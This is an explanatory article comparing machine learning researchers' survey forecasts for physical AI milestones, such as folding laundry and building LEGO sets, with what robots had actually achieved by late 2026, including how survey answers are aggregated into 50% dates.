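# Physical tasks in surveys of machine learning researchers: predicted dates and what happened

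## What the surveys asked and how an answer becomes a date

Since 2016, several large surveys have asked researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, to predict when AI will reach various milestones. A milestone can be a single task or a whole occupation. Most involve language, mathematics, programming or games, but a few are physical: folding laundry, building a LEGO set, running a road race on two legs, wiring a house, driving a truck and performing surgery. For each milestone, the surveys give the year by which respondents, taken together, thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. Some of those years have passed, so one can compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison depends on the exact question and on how a few dozen widely differing answers are combined into a single year.

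### The surveys and the people who answered

The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The questionnaire covered 32 tasks, but each respondent saw only a random few, so between 24 and 52 people answered on each task.

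In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a separate survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and kept 296 usable responses. They asked about 18 of the 2016 milestones, some reworded, and added a few new ones. They also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 but could match only 49 to their earlier answers.

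The 2022 round of ESPAI repeated the 32 tasks with minor edits and went to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which expanded to six publication venues. It had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15% and about four times as many people as in 2022. The 2023 survey kept all 32 tasks and added seven, including wiring a house. Each respondent judged four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The 2023 date for house wiring is therefore based on roughly eight times as many answers as the 2016 date for laundry.

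The respondents are experts in machine learning, and many of them may never have built a robot. Grace and colleagues raised this point in their 2017 paper and compared their results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who had asked a broader group an almost identical question about human-level AI. Walsh's roboticists gave a median of 2065 and his other AI experts 2061, both close to the ESPAI sample's 2057. Grace and colleagues allowed that the groups might still differ on other topics. One would expect roboticists to know more about physical tasks.

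### What counts as arrival

The ESPAI surveys asked when each task would become feasible. Respondents were told to count a task as feasible if at least one of the labs with the most resources could, if it chose, get it working in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This test is generous in that a task can pass it before anybody has a working machine, and the machine need not be cheap or on sale.

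Feasibility is also hard to check, since a task may be feasible without any lab having done it. For example, the 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, but no program had done so by 2022. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the task was still infeasible or no large lab had tried it. Their own survey had instead asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public". This stricter standard should produce later dates from respondents with the same beliefs about the technology.

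In practice, a judge of the ESPAI forecasts also has to rely on public demonstrations. A milestone is met if someone has publicly done what the wording describes, not met if nobody has, and disputed if the answer depends on how one reads the wording. Even when a milestone is not met, some lab might be able to do the task within a year but not have tried. This is less likely when many well-funded groups are openly trying.

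The survey uses a different test for occupations, which it considers fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents again had to consider feasibility and not adoption, so a law that kept driverless trucks off the roads would not by itself delay the milestone. This test is still harder to meet than the one for tasks, because the machine has to do the whole job and cost less than human workers. The word "unaided" also rules out teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely.

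Respondents seem to give different answers when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, even where the subject is nearly the same. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. One of their suggestions was that people may think of handling objects when they picture a job but forget it when they picture a task. A date for "surgeon" and a date for "fold laundry" are therefore not quite comparable.

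### The physical milestones

The table lists each physical milestone and the survey its date comes from. Each date is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Survey | Wording | Respondents | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2016 | Fold laundry, and do it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 30 | 5.6 years: about the start of 2022 |
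| LEGO | 2016 | "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 35 | 8.4 years: late 2024 |
| 5 km race | 2016 | "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with "a bipedal robot body" | 28 | 11.8 years: early 2028 |
| Truck driver | 2016 | Job title, under the test for occupations | No separate count | 2027 |
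| Retail salesperson | 2016 | Job title, under the test for occupations | No separate count | 2031 |
| Surgeon | 2016 | Job title, under the test for occupations | No separate count | 2053 |
| IKEA chair | 2019 | "A fully autonomous robot correctly assembles an IKEA chair faster than the median human", from the standard manual | 45 | About the start of 2027 |
| Driving in general | 2019 | "drive better than the median human across a wide range of driving conditions", where better means more safely and efficiently | 41 | Late 2027 |
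| House wiring | 2023 | From a one-sentence description and the information a human would get, "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", with no further human input | About 250 | 17 years: about 2040 |

The assembly questions are easy to confuse. ESPAI asked about LEGO but not furniture. The question about an IKEA chair comes from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used a stricter test of public achievement. That survey also asked about LEGO, but it allowed "specialized" robotics hardware, while the original 2016 ESPAI question required non-specialized hardware. A machine built specifically to assemble LEGO could therefore meet the 2019 wording but not the 2016 wording.

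None of the milestones concerns construction workers. The only occupations ESPAI named were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The closest task to building work is the 2023 house-wiring task, which covers only a small part of building a house and much less than an electrician's whole job. In 2023 respondents could also name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. The building trades were not among the five most common categories of answer, which were computing and mathematics, followed by science, health care, management and the arts.

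The retail salesperson forecast is the hardest of the set to classify as physical, because the question gave only a job title and shop work mixes conversation with fetching, folding and shelving. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% date of 2031 for automating the job, about nine years after their date for a robot that could fold clothes like a shop employee. That order makes sense if folding is one part of the work. Answers differed widely by where respondents took their first degree, with a median of 10 years for Asia and 20 for North America. The 50% date is still more than four years away, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

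Grace and colleagues did not publish a separate number of answers for the three occupations. The related 2016 question about automating all occupations received 97 responses, which suggests that the dates for the three occupations are also based on a modest number of answers.

### Two ways of asking

ESPAI asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, receive fixed probabilities and state how many years it will take until the chance of the milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half receive fixed years and state the chance that the milestone will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two framings are logically equivalent, since both give points on the respondent's cumulative probability curve.

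People answer differently depending on whether they are given probabilities or years. The 2016 answers about a laundry robot, which Zhang and colleagues reprinted in their analysis, show how large the difference can be. Fourteen people were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years. The medians of their raw answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. Sixteen people were given fixed years and asked for the probability. Their median for success within 10 years, or by 2026, was 55%, compared with 90% in the first group.

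The same pattern runs through the whole series. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) illustrates it with the 2023 answers about the retail salesperson. The median answer among people given fixed years was a 50% chance by 2043, but only about 15% of people given fixed probabilities put the 50% point that late or later. Nobody knows which framing produces better forecasts, so the ESPAI team gives the two equal weight. The published date therefore combines quite different answers, and "5.6 years" is less precise than it looks.

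### From three points to one year

Each respondent has supplied only three points, but the analysts need a probability for every future year, so they first fit a curve to each person's answers. They assume that the person's belief follows a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative form, *F(t)*, starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. A shape parameter controls how the probability bunches up, and a scale parameter stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer searches for the two values that give the smallest total squared difference between the stated probability *p* and *F(t)* at the three points.

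A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot fit all three points exactly. For a respondent who gave exactly the median laundry answers above, a curve that passes through 10% at year 2 and 50% at year 5.5 does not reach 90% until nearly year 12, although the person said year 10. The fitting procedure can spread or shift such errors but usually cannot remove them. Adamczewski found some poor fits in the 2023 data, including one where the respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150 and the fitted curve showed 99.98%. The worst fits missed the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. Adamczewski then repeated the analysis with more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, and the combined forecast hardly moved, so the choice of gamma curves has little effect on the published dates.

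Next comes the averaging. For each future year *t*, the analysts take the value of every person's curve and compute the ordinary mean:

*A(t)* = [*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*] / *n*

The aggregate median is the year in which *A(t)* reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents' curves are at 80%, 60% and 10% in 2030. The average is 50%, so 2030 is the aggregate median, even though two of the three people thought the milestone would more likely than not be reached by then. The aggregate median can therefore differ from the median answer. For LEGO in 2016, the median answer to the direct question about a 50% chance was 10 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% at 8.4 years.

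Averaging probabilities also limits the effect of extreme answers. At least one of the fourteen people who gave years for laundry put the 50% point a century away, which raises the mean of the raw answers to 15.1 years. In the averaged curve, that person can lower the probability for any year by at most one part in thirty.

The method of combining the curves matters more than their shape. For truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, Adamczewski found that the median of the individual probabilities is lower than the mean in the early years and higher later, so the median describes a more confident group. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

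Zhang and colleagues used a third method, drawing a single curve from the median of everyone's shape values and the median of everyone's scale values. They cited evidence that this method yields more accurate forecasts and resists outliers. Applied to the 2016 answers, it moves the laundry date only from 2022.1 to 2024.1, but it moves the LEGO date much further. The same 35 people's LEGO answers yield 2024.8, which has passed, under the averaging method and 2035.3, which is more than eight years away, under the median method.

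The raw answers fit the earlier date better. Among those who gave years for LEGO, the median answer for a 50% chance was 10 years, or 2026. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 58% within 10 years and 85% within 20. A 50% date about 19 years away fits neither group. It probably arises because choosing middle values for the curve's shape and scale separately can produce a curve that matches nobody's opinion. The table therefore uses dates from the averaging method for every milestone, including the two from 2019. With the other method, the IKEA chair would move from the start of 2027 to late 2028.

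### What a passed date means

A 50% date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the forecaster judges these odds perfectly, about half of the events will happen by their dates. If all of them did, that would suggest the dates were too late. So when a 50% date passes without the event, that is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

Several passed dates together carry more weight than one, but less than their number suggests. By December 2026, two of the 50% dates in the table have passed, those for laundry and LEGO. If the two milestones were independent and the odds well judged, the chance that both would miss their 50% dates would be one in four. But they are hardly independent, because both need robots that can handle small or floppy objects quickly and precisely, and slow progress in manipulation would delay both. If they always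 arrived or failed together, the chance would be one in two.

A better check uses all the milestones and the full probability curve for each. Zhang and colleagues added up the probabilities that the 2016 forecasts gave to reaching each milestone by 1 January 2022 and got an expected total of 3.9, with a plausible range of one to seven. They counted two milestones as achieved, one in Atari games and one in poker, which is within that range. But a test with such a wide range can detect only large errors, and their count left out several language tasks that may have been feasible but that nobody had tried under the survey's wording.

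The later parts of the curves will be a better test of the forecasts for physical tasks. Under the averaging method, the 2016 forecast reaches 75% in late 2030 for laundry and in 2034 for LEGO, so the respondents left a one in four chance that each task would take longer. If no robot can fold laundry at a shop worker's pace by 2031, the case that they were too optimistic will be much stronger than it was when 2022 passed.

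## Folding laundry as fast as a shop worker

The task was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". It had the earliest 50% date of all the physical milestones, and that date has passed. Grace and colleagues ran their survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, and the median answer gave a 90% chance within ten years. That period had also ended by the end of June 2026, although the combined forecast gave a lower chance for the same period.

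In February 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* judged that nobody had publicly met the laundry milestone. Folding robots have improved greatly since then, and some now work in hotels, industrial laundries and private homes. Whether any of them meets the 2016 wording depends on how neatly and quickly it folds and how many kinds of garment it can handle.

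### What the wording requires

The survey's standard was the speed of folding each item. A robot that takes longer than a shop employee to fold a shirt doesn't meet it, even if the robot works all night and folds more clothes in a day than the employee does in a shift. The median employee is an ordinary worker, but one who folds clothes every day and is probably quicker and neater than most people at home.

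"Laundry" is an odd word for what clothing shop staff fold, which is mostly clean stock and whatever customers have unfolded. It is unclear whether respondents pictured socks, towels and bedsheets. A fair reading is the sort of clothes that a shop keeps folded on its shelves, taken from an untidy heap. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University noted in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process from carrying the basket to ironing, but the 2016 wording covers only folding, not washing, drying or ironing.

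The survey gave no folding time for a shop employee, and the robot makers that compare their machines with people report percentages rather than seconds. Most adults can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute, and people who do it for a living are unlikely to be slower, so one minute per T-shirt is a generous limit for a robot. This is a rough estimate based on household folding, not a measurement of shop staff, but it is good enough for judging a machine that needs two minutes or more.

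### Why cloth is difficult

Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, three for each. From these numbers, a robot can calculate where every corner of a box of known size is. No such short description exists for a T-shirt, because each part of the cloth can move separately. If a computer approximates the shirt as a net of 1,000 points, it needs 3,000 numbers to describe how the shirt is lying, and nearly all of them will be different the next time the shirt lands in the basket.

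Most of a crumpled shirt is also hidden from the robot's cameras, which show only the outer surface. The robot has to find the hem, shoulders and sleeves, which may be inside out or trapped under another garment. Fung gives the example of a pair of trousers twisted around a towel. The robot therefore often has to pull the cloth around to find out what it is holding, and every pull changes the shape again.

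Much of the work comes before the first fold, because the robot must separate one item from the heap, find two good places to grip it and spread it flat. Folding then takes a fairly short series of movements, although layers can slip whenever the robot lets go to change its grip.

People who work on home robots differ on how forgiving laundry folding is. In an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), the roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out that a robot that drops a garment usually does no damage, which makes folding a fairly safe first chore. Kyle Vogt, founder of the start-up The Bot Company, prefers to begin with picking up toys. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Vogt thinks 90–95% reliability is enough for toys, while laundry needs near-perfect execution. The two views are compatible because a dropped shirt does no harm, but a robot saves its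 owner little work if one shirt in ten has to be refolded.

### From 25 minutes to two

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to take towels from a pile and fold them. The robot held up each towel, turned it in front of its cameras and searched the images for corners to grip. It folded all 50 towels in the test but took about 25 minutes per towel. According to Michigan Public (2022), Abbeel spent years working just on towels.

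SpeedFolding, which Yahav Avigal and colleagues at Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented in 2022, was more than ten times faster. They trained a neural network on 4,300 actions, some labelled by hand. The network took an image of a crumpled garment and chose where each of the robot's two arms should grip and which of several ready-made movements to use, such as flinging the cloth out flat. Once the garment was smooth, the robot folded it along lines a user had specified. It took just under two minutes per garment on average and succeeded 93% of the time. SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems.

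Companies had meanwhile tried and failed to sell folding machines to households. The Japanese Laundroid cost $16,000 and took roughly five to ten minutes to fold a T-shirt, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared several times at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, but its makers never delivered one to a customer. Users also had to do the hardest step themselves, clipping each garment to the front of the machine. 凤凰网 attributes the failure of these products to high cost and poor reliability.

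### How current robots learn to fold

SpeedFolding chose from a short list of movements that its designers had programmed. Most newer systems instead use a learned policy, which is a neural network that receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Many times a second, it outputs the next small movement of the arms and grippers, with no hand-written rule for steps such as finding a sleeve.

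Training usually starts with people demonstrating how to fold clothes, either by steering a robot's arms or by wearing sensors on their own hands, while a computer records the images and movements. A neural network then learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the images, a method called imitation learning. But small errors tend to build up. A robot that grips a sleeve slightly off-centre may crumple the cloth in a way that never occurred in the demonstrations, leaving it with no good example to follow.

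Practice on the robot is meant to fix this. The robot folds on its own, people or software pick out the failures, and the developers train the network further on corrections and successful recoveries. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has used both stages. In 2024 it trained a model called π0 on a wide range of robot data, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) for tasks that included laundry. In late 2025 it added practice with human corrections and reinforcement learning, in which a network is trained to favour actions that lead to success. The company reported that the new model, π*0.6, could fold laundry in real homes. On some of its hardest tasks, the added practice more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures.

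Sunday, a Californian start-up founded in 2024, collects demonstrations with a glove that people can wear at home while they do chores, with no robot present. The glove's shape and sensors closely match the hand of Memo, Sunday's wheeled robot, so the recorded movements transfer to the robot. The glove costs about $200 to make, according to 凤凰网's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), which makes it an inexpensive way around the general shortage of robot training data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a dataset of about 10 million household routines from more than 500 homes. In a second stage, Sunday's own robots practise and correct their mistakes.

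Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), a report on the model that controls Memo, describes a test of how much the glove recordings contribute. The company gave several versions of the model the same final training on robots in its own building, but varied how much of the glove data each version had learned from beforehand. With no glove data, the robot folded successfully 96% of the time in settings like those of the final training, but only 14% of the time in new settings with new garments. With 12% of the data, success in new settings rose to 90%, and with all of it to 100%. Each figure rests on only 50 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the rise from 14% to 90% is far too large to be chance.

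A model trained on half of the recordings, selected for quality, succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 64% for one trained on a random half. Sunday also trained four copies of the model, each on a single demonstration of a new folding technique, and all four then used their technique on a garment that was not in that training. The result is striking if it holds up, but a test with one unfamiliar garment cannot show how reliably the robot applies a new technique.

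### Towels and napkins at work

The best comparisons with human speed come from commercial laundries and restaurants, where customers pay for output. DYNA-1, a model from the Californian company Dyna Robotics, folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a success rate of over 99.4% at 60% of human speed. Dyna's machine has two fixed arms and, according to heise online, works up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

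A percentage of "human speed" is hard to interpret without the human's time, and the human standard in that test looks lenient. Seven hundred napkins in 24 hours is about one every two minutes. If this was 60% of human speed, the person took around 75 seconds per napkin, which is slow unless the restaurant wanted an elaborate fold.

A late 2026 test by the French start-up Gobano Robotics allows a clearer comparison with a human worker. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that the company's robot spent an 18-hour shift on the floor of an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them. Gobano said the robot succeeded 99.5% of the time and had 68% of a human worker's output. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, explains that the robot checks its own result and can start again without help if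 it misses its grip or the towel falls in an unexpected position.

Gobano's 68% is probably the closest published figure to the survey's comparison, but it involves a different worker and a much easier item. Someone who folds towels all day in an industrial laundry may well be faster at it than a shop employee. However, white towels from one laundry are all much alike, and a towel is a rectangle with no sleeves, collar or inside.

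### Robots for the home

A robot in a private home has to handle a greater variety of clothes, and several companies are trying to build one. Weave Robotics sells Isaac 0, a stationary folding machine. When Sacra described it, the company was already delivering it to homes around San Francisco at $7,999. By July 2026 the company was also taking pre-orders for a successor, Isaac 1, at $8,000 (Morgan, 2026, *Forget the LG CLOiD*). Figure, which makes humanoid robots, released a video of its Figure 02 folding towels without human help (The Rundown, *Figure 02 now folds laundry*). Google DeepMind has shown robots folding laundry under the control of its Gemini Robotics 2 model (Park, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores*).

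Videos like these show that a robot has folded something at least once. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, complained to Business Insider in July 2026 that viewers usually cannot tell how many attempts a company made or under what conditions. Some home robots also rely on human operators. DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual reality headset controls Neo, a humanoid from the company 1X, when it attempts laundry. Folding controlled by a person cannot count towards a milestone for AI.

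Even well-funded companies' robots struggle in unfamiliar homes. Figure set out to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and about a month in it reported a sixfold rise in its robots' success at chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*). The improved system still completed only 56% of its tasks across 30 homes that were new to it (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*). It made beds successfully 67% of the time and tidied toys 40% of the time. Making a bed, like folding laundry, involves handling cloth, so the results give some idea of what Sunday was attempting.

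### What Sunday measured in July 2026

Sunday reported in July 2026 that Memo had folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) in unfamiliar homes. Each attempt involved one garment and succeeded if the robot folded it and put it on the stack without help. The clothes started in a pile on a bed, in a basket on the bed or in a basket on the floor. Sunday had used no data from these homes or garments to train the robot for the task, and it kept the model unchanged throughout.

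The company also timed every successful fold, from when Memo began to pick up the garment until the garment was on the stack, including any retries. The median was 2 minutes 13 seconds and the mean 2 minutes 19 seconds. The table shows median times, except in the column for the fastest tenth, where 10% of folds were faster than the time shown.

| Garment | Attempts | Success | Median time | Fastest tenth | Mean quality, out of 5 |
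|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts | 98 | 100% | 1 min 14 s | 53 s | 4.78 |
| Sleeveless tops | 7 | 100% | 1 min 52 s | 1 min 37 s | 5.00 |
| Trousers | 85 | 98.8% | 2 min 4 s | 1 min 27 s | 4.82 |
| Blouses | 19 | 94.7% | 2 min 13 s | 1 min 44 s | 4.61 |
| T-shirts | 312 | 99.0% | 2 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s | 4.67 |
| Leggings | 54 | 96.3% | 2 min 16 s | 1 min 33 s | 4.88 |
| Polo shirts | 46 | 100% | 2 min 19 s | 1 min 58 s | 4.63 |
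| Long-sleeved tops, thick | 85 | 100% | 2 min 22 s | 1 min 54 s | 4.76 |
| Long-sleeved tops, thin | 79 | 100% | 2 min 44 s | 2 min 6 s | 4.66 |
| All | 785 | 99.1% | 2 min 13 s | 1 min 22 s | 4.72 |

Memo is thus no faster than SpeedFolding was in 2022, and on average a little slower. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Memo also had to fetch and stack the garment, on beds of different heights and in rooms it had never been in. Still, robots seem to have improved much more in reliability and range than in speed over those four years.

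The quality score starts at five stars, and graders took off one for each kind of flaw: an edge misaligned by more than two inches, more than two inches of excess cloth folded inwards, a sleeve, leg or hood sticking out by more than two inches, and bad placement on the stack. Nearly three-quarters of the completed folds had no flaw by this standard, and 98.3% had at most one. One person graded each video and a second reviewed it. Both worked for Sunday, which set the rules beforehand. Sunday also put all the videos online, so outsiders can check the grades, which most robot companies don't make possible.

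Sunday excluded socks, bras, underwear and accessories from the test, saying that people usually pair, sort or hang them. T-shirts made up 40% of the attempts, and blouses, which had the lowest success rate, made up only 2%. Sunday guesses that thin, very flexible cloth gives the robot fewer steady shapes to aim for. The robot failed one of its 19 attempts at blouses, which is too little evidence to tell whether they are really harder to fold. Its slow times on thin long-sleeved tops also suggest that thin cloth is harder, though.

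### Memo in twenty homes

Sunday lent its Memo robots to 20 households from its waiting list in the autumn of 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) gives the fullest account of the trial. Over several weeks, the robots handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions, or about 15 garments a session. They ran without teleoperation for 99.8% of the task time and had no hardware failures. Sunday calls the trial the largest deployment so far of a robot that handles objects in homes.

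Each household could also use an app to tell Memo how to sort more than 20 types of clothing into four piles, and the model followed these preferences without further training. People started the robot by voice in 77% of sessions at first and 91% a week later. Before the trial, Sunday ran over 4,400 hours of tests on more than 2,000 garments. It updated the software about once a week during the trial, so the model may have been better at the end than at the start.

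The 99.8% is the share of working time in which no person was controlling the robot remotely, so it doesn't measure how well the robot folded. The 1,860 counts all the garments handled, including any folded badly. Sunday's 99.1% from July is a success rate, but it comes from a test the company staged, not from families using the robot as they liked.

Sunday gave no time per garment for the trial. If Memo kept to its July average of 2 minutes 19 seconds, 1,860 garments would have taken about 72 hours, and the 0.2% of that time under remote control would have been roughly nine minutes. The average intervention lasted just under three minutes, which suggests about three interventions in the whole trial. That is impressive for robots working in strangers' bedrooms, even if the true pace was somewhat different. At the July pace, a typical session would have lasted over half an hour, which would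 matter a great deal in a shop but very little to a family that had left the robot to work unattended.

### Has a robot met the milestone?

The evidence supports "met" on range. Memo folds most of what a clothing shop keeps on its shelves, in sizes from XXS to 8XL, and it has done so from heaps and baskets in unfamiliar homes. Sunday's test included few blouses and no underwear, and it had no separate results for jackets, dresses or button-front shirts. A strict reader could require these before accepting "met". But the survey's wording did not require folding "any garment", whereas its LEGO task covered "any LEGO set", and an employee who struggled with a silk blouse would still count as an ordinary shop employee.

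The quality of Memo's folding is disputed. Sunday filmed Memo and a person folding matching garments side by side and found the results similar in alignment, compactness and stability. Memo's star ratings are also high, but an edge can be almost two inches out of line without losing a star. That tolerance is fine for a drawer at home, but shirts on a shop table are supposed to look identical. Nobody has graded shop employees by Sunday's rules or Memo by a shop manager's standards, so the case for "met" depends on treating a household standard as a retail one.

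Memo does not meet the speed requirement. Its median time for a T-shirt is 2 minutes 15 seconds, more than double the generous limit of one minute, and even the fastest tenth of its T-shirts took up to 1 minute 50 seconds. Memo would match the median shop employee only if that employee folded fewer than 27 T-shirts an hour. The robot comes close to a minute only with shorts. 凤凰网 reported in August 2026 that some competing home robots also need several minutes per garment.

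Memo may be slow by choice. Homecrux, a website about home products, wrote when Memo was launched that it moves at half a person's speed for safety. The survey's standard was what a top lab could get working within a year, so a speed limit that a start-up chose for safety around children might not count against the forecast. But doubling the speed of every movement would only bring the time for a T-shirt down to about 67 seconds, assuming the cloth behaves as well when the robot handles it faster. Gobano and Dyna have strong commercial reasons to be quick, and their robots fold flat rectangles of cloth at 60–68% of a worker's pace.

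Industrial machines have long folded shirts and towels faster than people can, but a worker has to untangle each item and feed it in flat, which is the part of the job that is hard for a robot. Counting these machines would make the 2016 question pointless, because they were already faster than people when the survey went out.

The milestone as a whole was not met by December 2026, because the wording requires a robot to fold both as well and as fast as the employee. This verdict is less secure than it would be for a task that robots could barely attempt, since Sunday has largely removed the main obstacles of 2022, reliability and range, leaving speed as the main shortfall. Under the survey's definition, a later demonstration could also change the verdict. If a lab shows a robot folding mixed shirts from a heap at a shop employee's pace in the autumn of 2027, the task was probably already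 feasible at the end of 2026, and the forecast's 50% date will have been about five years too early.

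## Building any LEGO set from its instructions

The LEGO task is much further from being met than the laundry task, even though it has no speed requirement and the laundry task requires a robot to match a shop employee's pace. Its 50% date was late 2024, but by December 2026 nobody had shown a robot that could open an ordinary set, follow the booklet and finish the model.

Robots could do very little with LEGO when the survey went out. Grace and colleagues told respondents about a 2016 result by Fu and others, in which a robot joined single large LEGO pieces. The robot used a learned model to predict the effects of its movements and kept correcting the model as it worked.

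### What the wording demands

The hardest requirement in the question is that the robot be able to build "any" set. The largest set LEGO had sold by 2016, a model of the Taj Mahal, has 5,922 pieces, and LEGO has since sold a world map with more than 11,000. Besides rectangular bricks, sets contain parts such as hinges, gears, axles, rubber tyres and stickers. A fair test would need a large and varied sample of sets, though not every set, chosen by someone other than the robot's makers.

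The robot gets only "the pieces and instructions". The pieces arrive loose and mixed in bags, and the instructions are a booklet of pictures with hardly any words. A robot doesn't have to read the booklet if it receives a digital file with every brick's position, or search for bricks if they are in known places.

The hardware must also be "non-specialized". A general-purpose arm with an ordinary two-fingered gripper clearly qualifies. An ordinary arm with a special tool for holding LEGO bricks is a harder case. Researchers have a good reason to use such a tool because bricks are small relative to conventional grippers, as Carnegie Mellon's *PROMPT-TO-PRODUCT · PHYSICAL AI* explains. But a tool that snaps onto LEGO studs is of little use for anything else, so the most natural reading of the question excludes it.

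### Reading the booklet

Like a person following the booklet, the robot has to compare each picture with the one before to find the new pieces. For each new piece, it must identify the type, the studs it sits on and the direction it faces, even if other bricks partly hide it. Then it has to find the same spot on the real model, which may be facing a different way from the picture.

*JARVIS* (2026) tested this skill in 50 simulated tasks. In each task, an AI model received a partly built LEGO structure and the next pages of a picture manual, then wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm. In a check of how well the models understood the manual before the arm moved, the best model correctly identified only 25% of the required steps.

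Most of the nine models were about a year old when the study came out, and newer ones are probably much better at this. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models can spot mistakes in IKEA furniture from a photograph. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). Spotting one mistake is easier than understanding a whole instruction booklet, but reading the instructions may soon no longer be the main obstacle.

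### From loose bricks to a solid model

Next the robot has to find the right piece, which may be one small grey piece in a heap of hundreds. LEGO researchers usually remove this step so that they can study assembly. In *BrickCraft* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people sorted the bricks by colour and shape and put them on rails at fixed locations. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments below, the bricks started on a baseplate in positions given to the software in advance.

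The order of assembly matters because a half-built model can collapse even if the finished one is sturdy. The booklet's order suits human hands, which can hold a wobbly part from below while pressing on it from above. A robot may need a different order. Many systems find one by "assembly by disassembly": a program starts with the finished model, removes one brick at a time and reverses the sequence at the end. In *BrickCraft*, the program removes a brick only if

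- it connects to another brick in a way the robot has learned to handle,
- the cameras can see both bricks,
- the gripper can reach it without hitting anything, and
- the remaining structure will stand up.

The program in *Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also checks whether the structure can withstand the robot's push. It calculates the forces between all the bricks, treating the push as an extra brick weighing one kilogram. If the structure would break, a second arm can support it from below. The program represents this support as a brick weighing minus one kilogram.

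Pressing a brick into place requires both accuracy and the right force. *The Robots Build Now, Too*, a 2025 post by the robotics company Generalist, puts the precision needed for LEGO at less than a millimetre. In *APEX-MR*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the positions of the robot and baseplate beforehand but still had errors of around a millimetre, partly because LEGO structures tilt as they grow. Their robots corrected for this using force sensors at the wrist. When Yu and colleagues ran their robot without force readings, its success rate fell from 90% to 67.5% over 40 trials, because it sometimes let go before the bricks had locked together.

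Finally, the robot has to notice its mistakes and repair them. Robots can already detect many failures by comparing camera images of the structure with a computer image of what it should look like. Repair is much harder. *JARVIS* disturbed 25 tasks and gave AI models a chance to recover, but the average score rose only from 54.7 to 55.1 out of 100, and only eight tasks improved.

### What robots have built

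Huang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University produced the largest of these physical builds, assembling models of up to 47 commercial LEGO pieces, some with fragile overhangs. They used two ordinary industrial arms, each holding a tool shaped to grip LEGO studs. One arm could support the structure while the other pressed on a brick, or hand over a brick to be attached from below. The software received the assembly order, the brick positions and a set of predefined skills. The team also planned a 258-piece chair in simulation, but the simulator couldn't reproduce the grip between bricks and assumed that every action succeeded.

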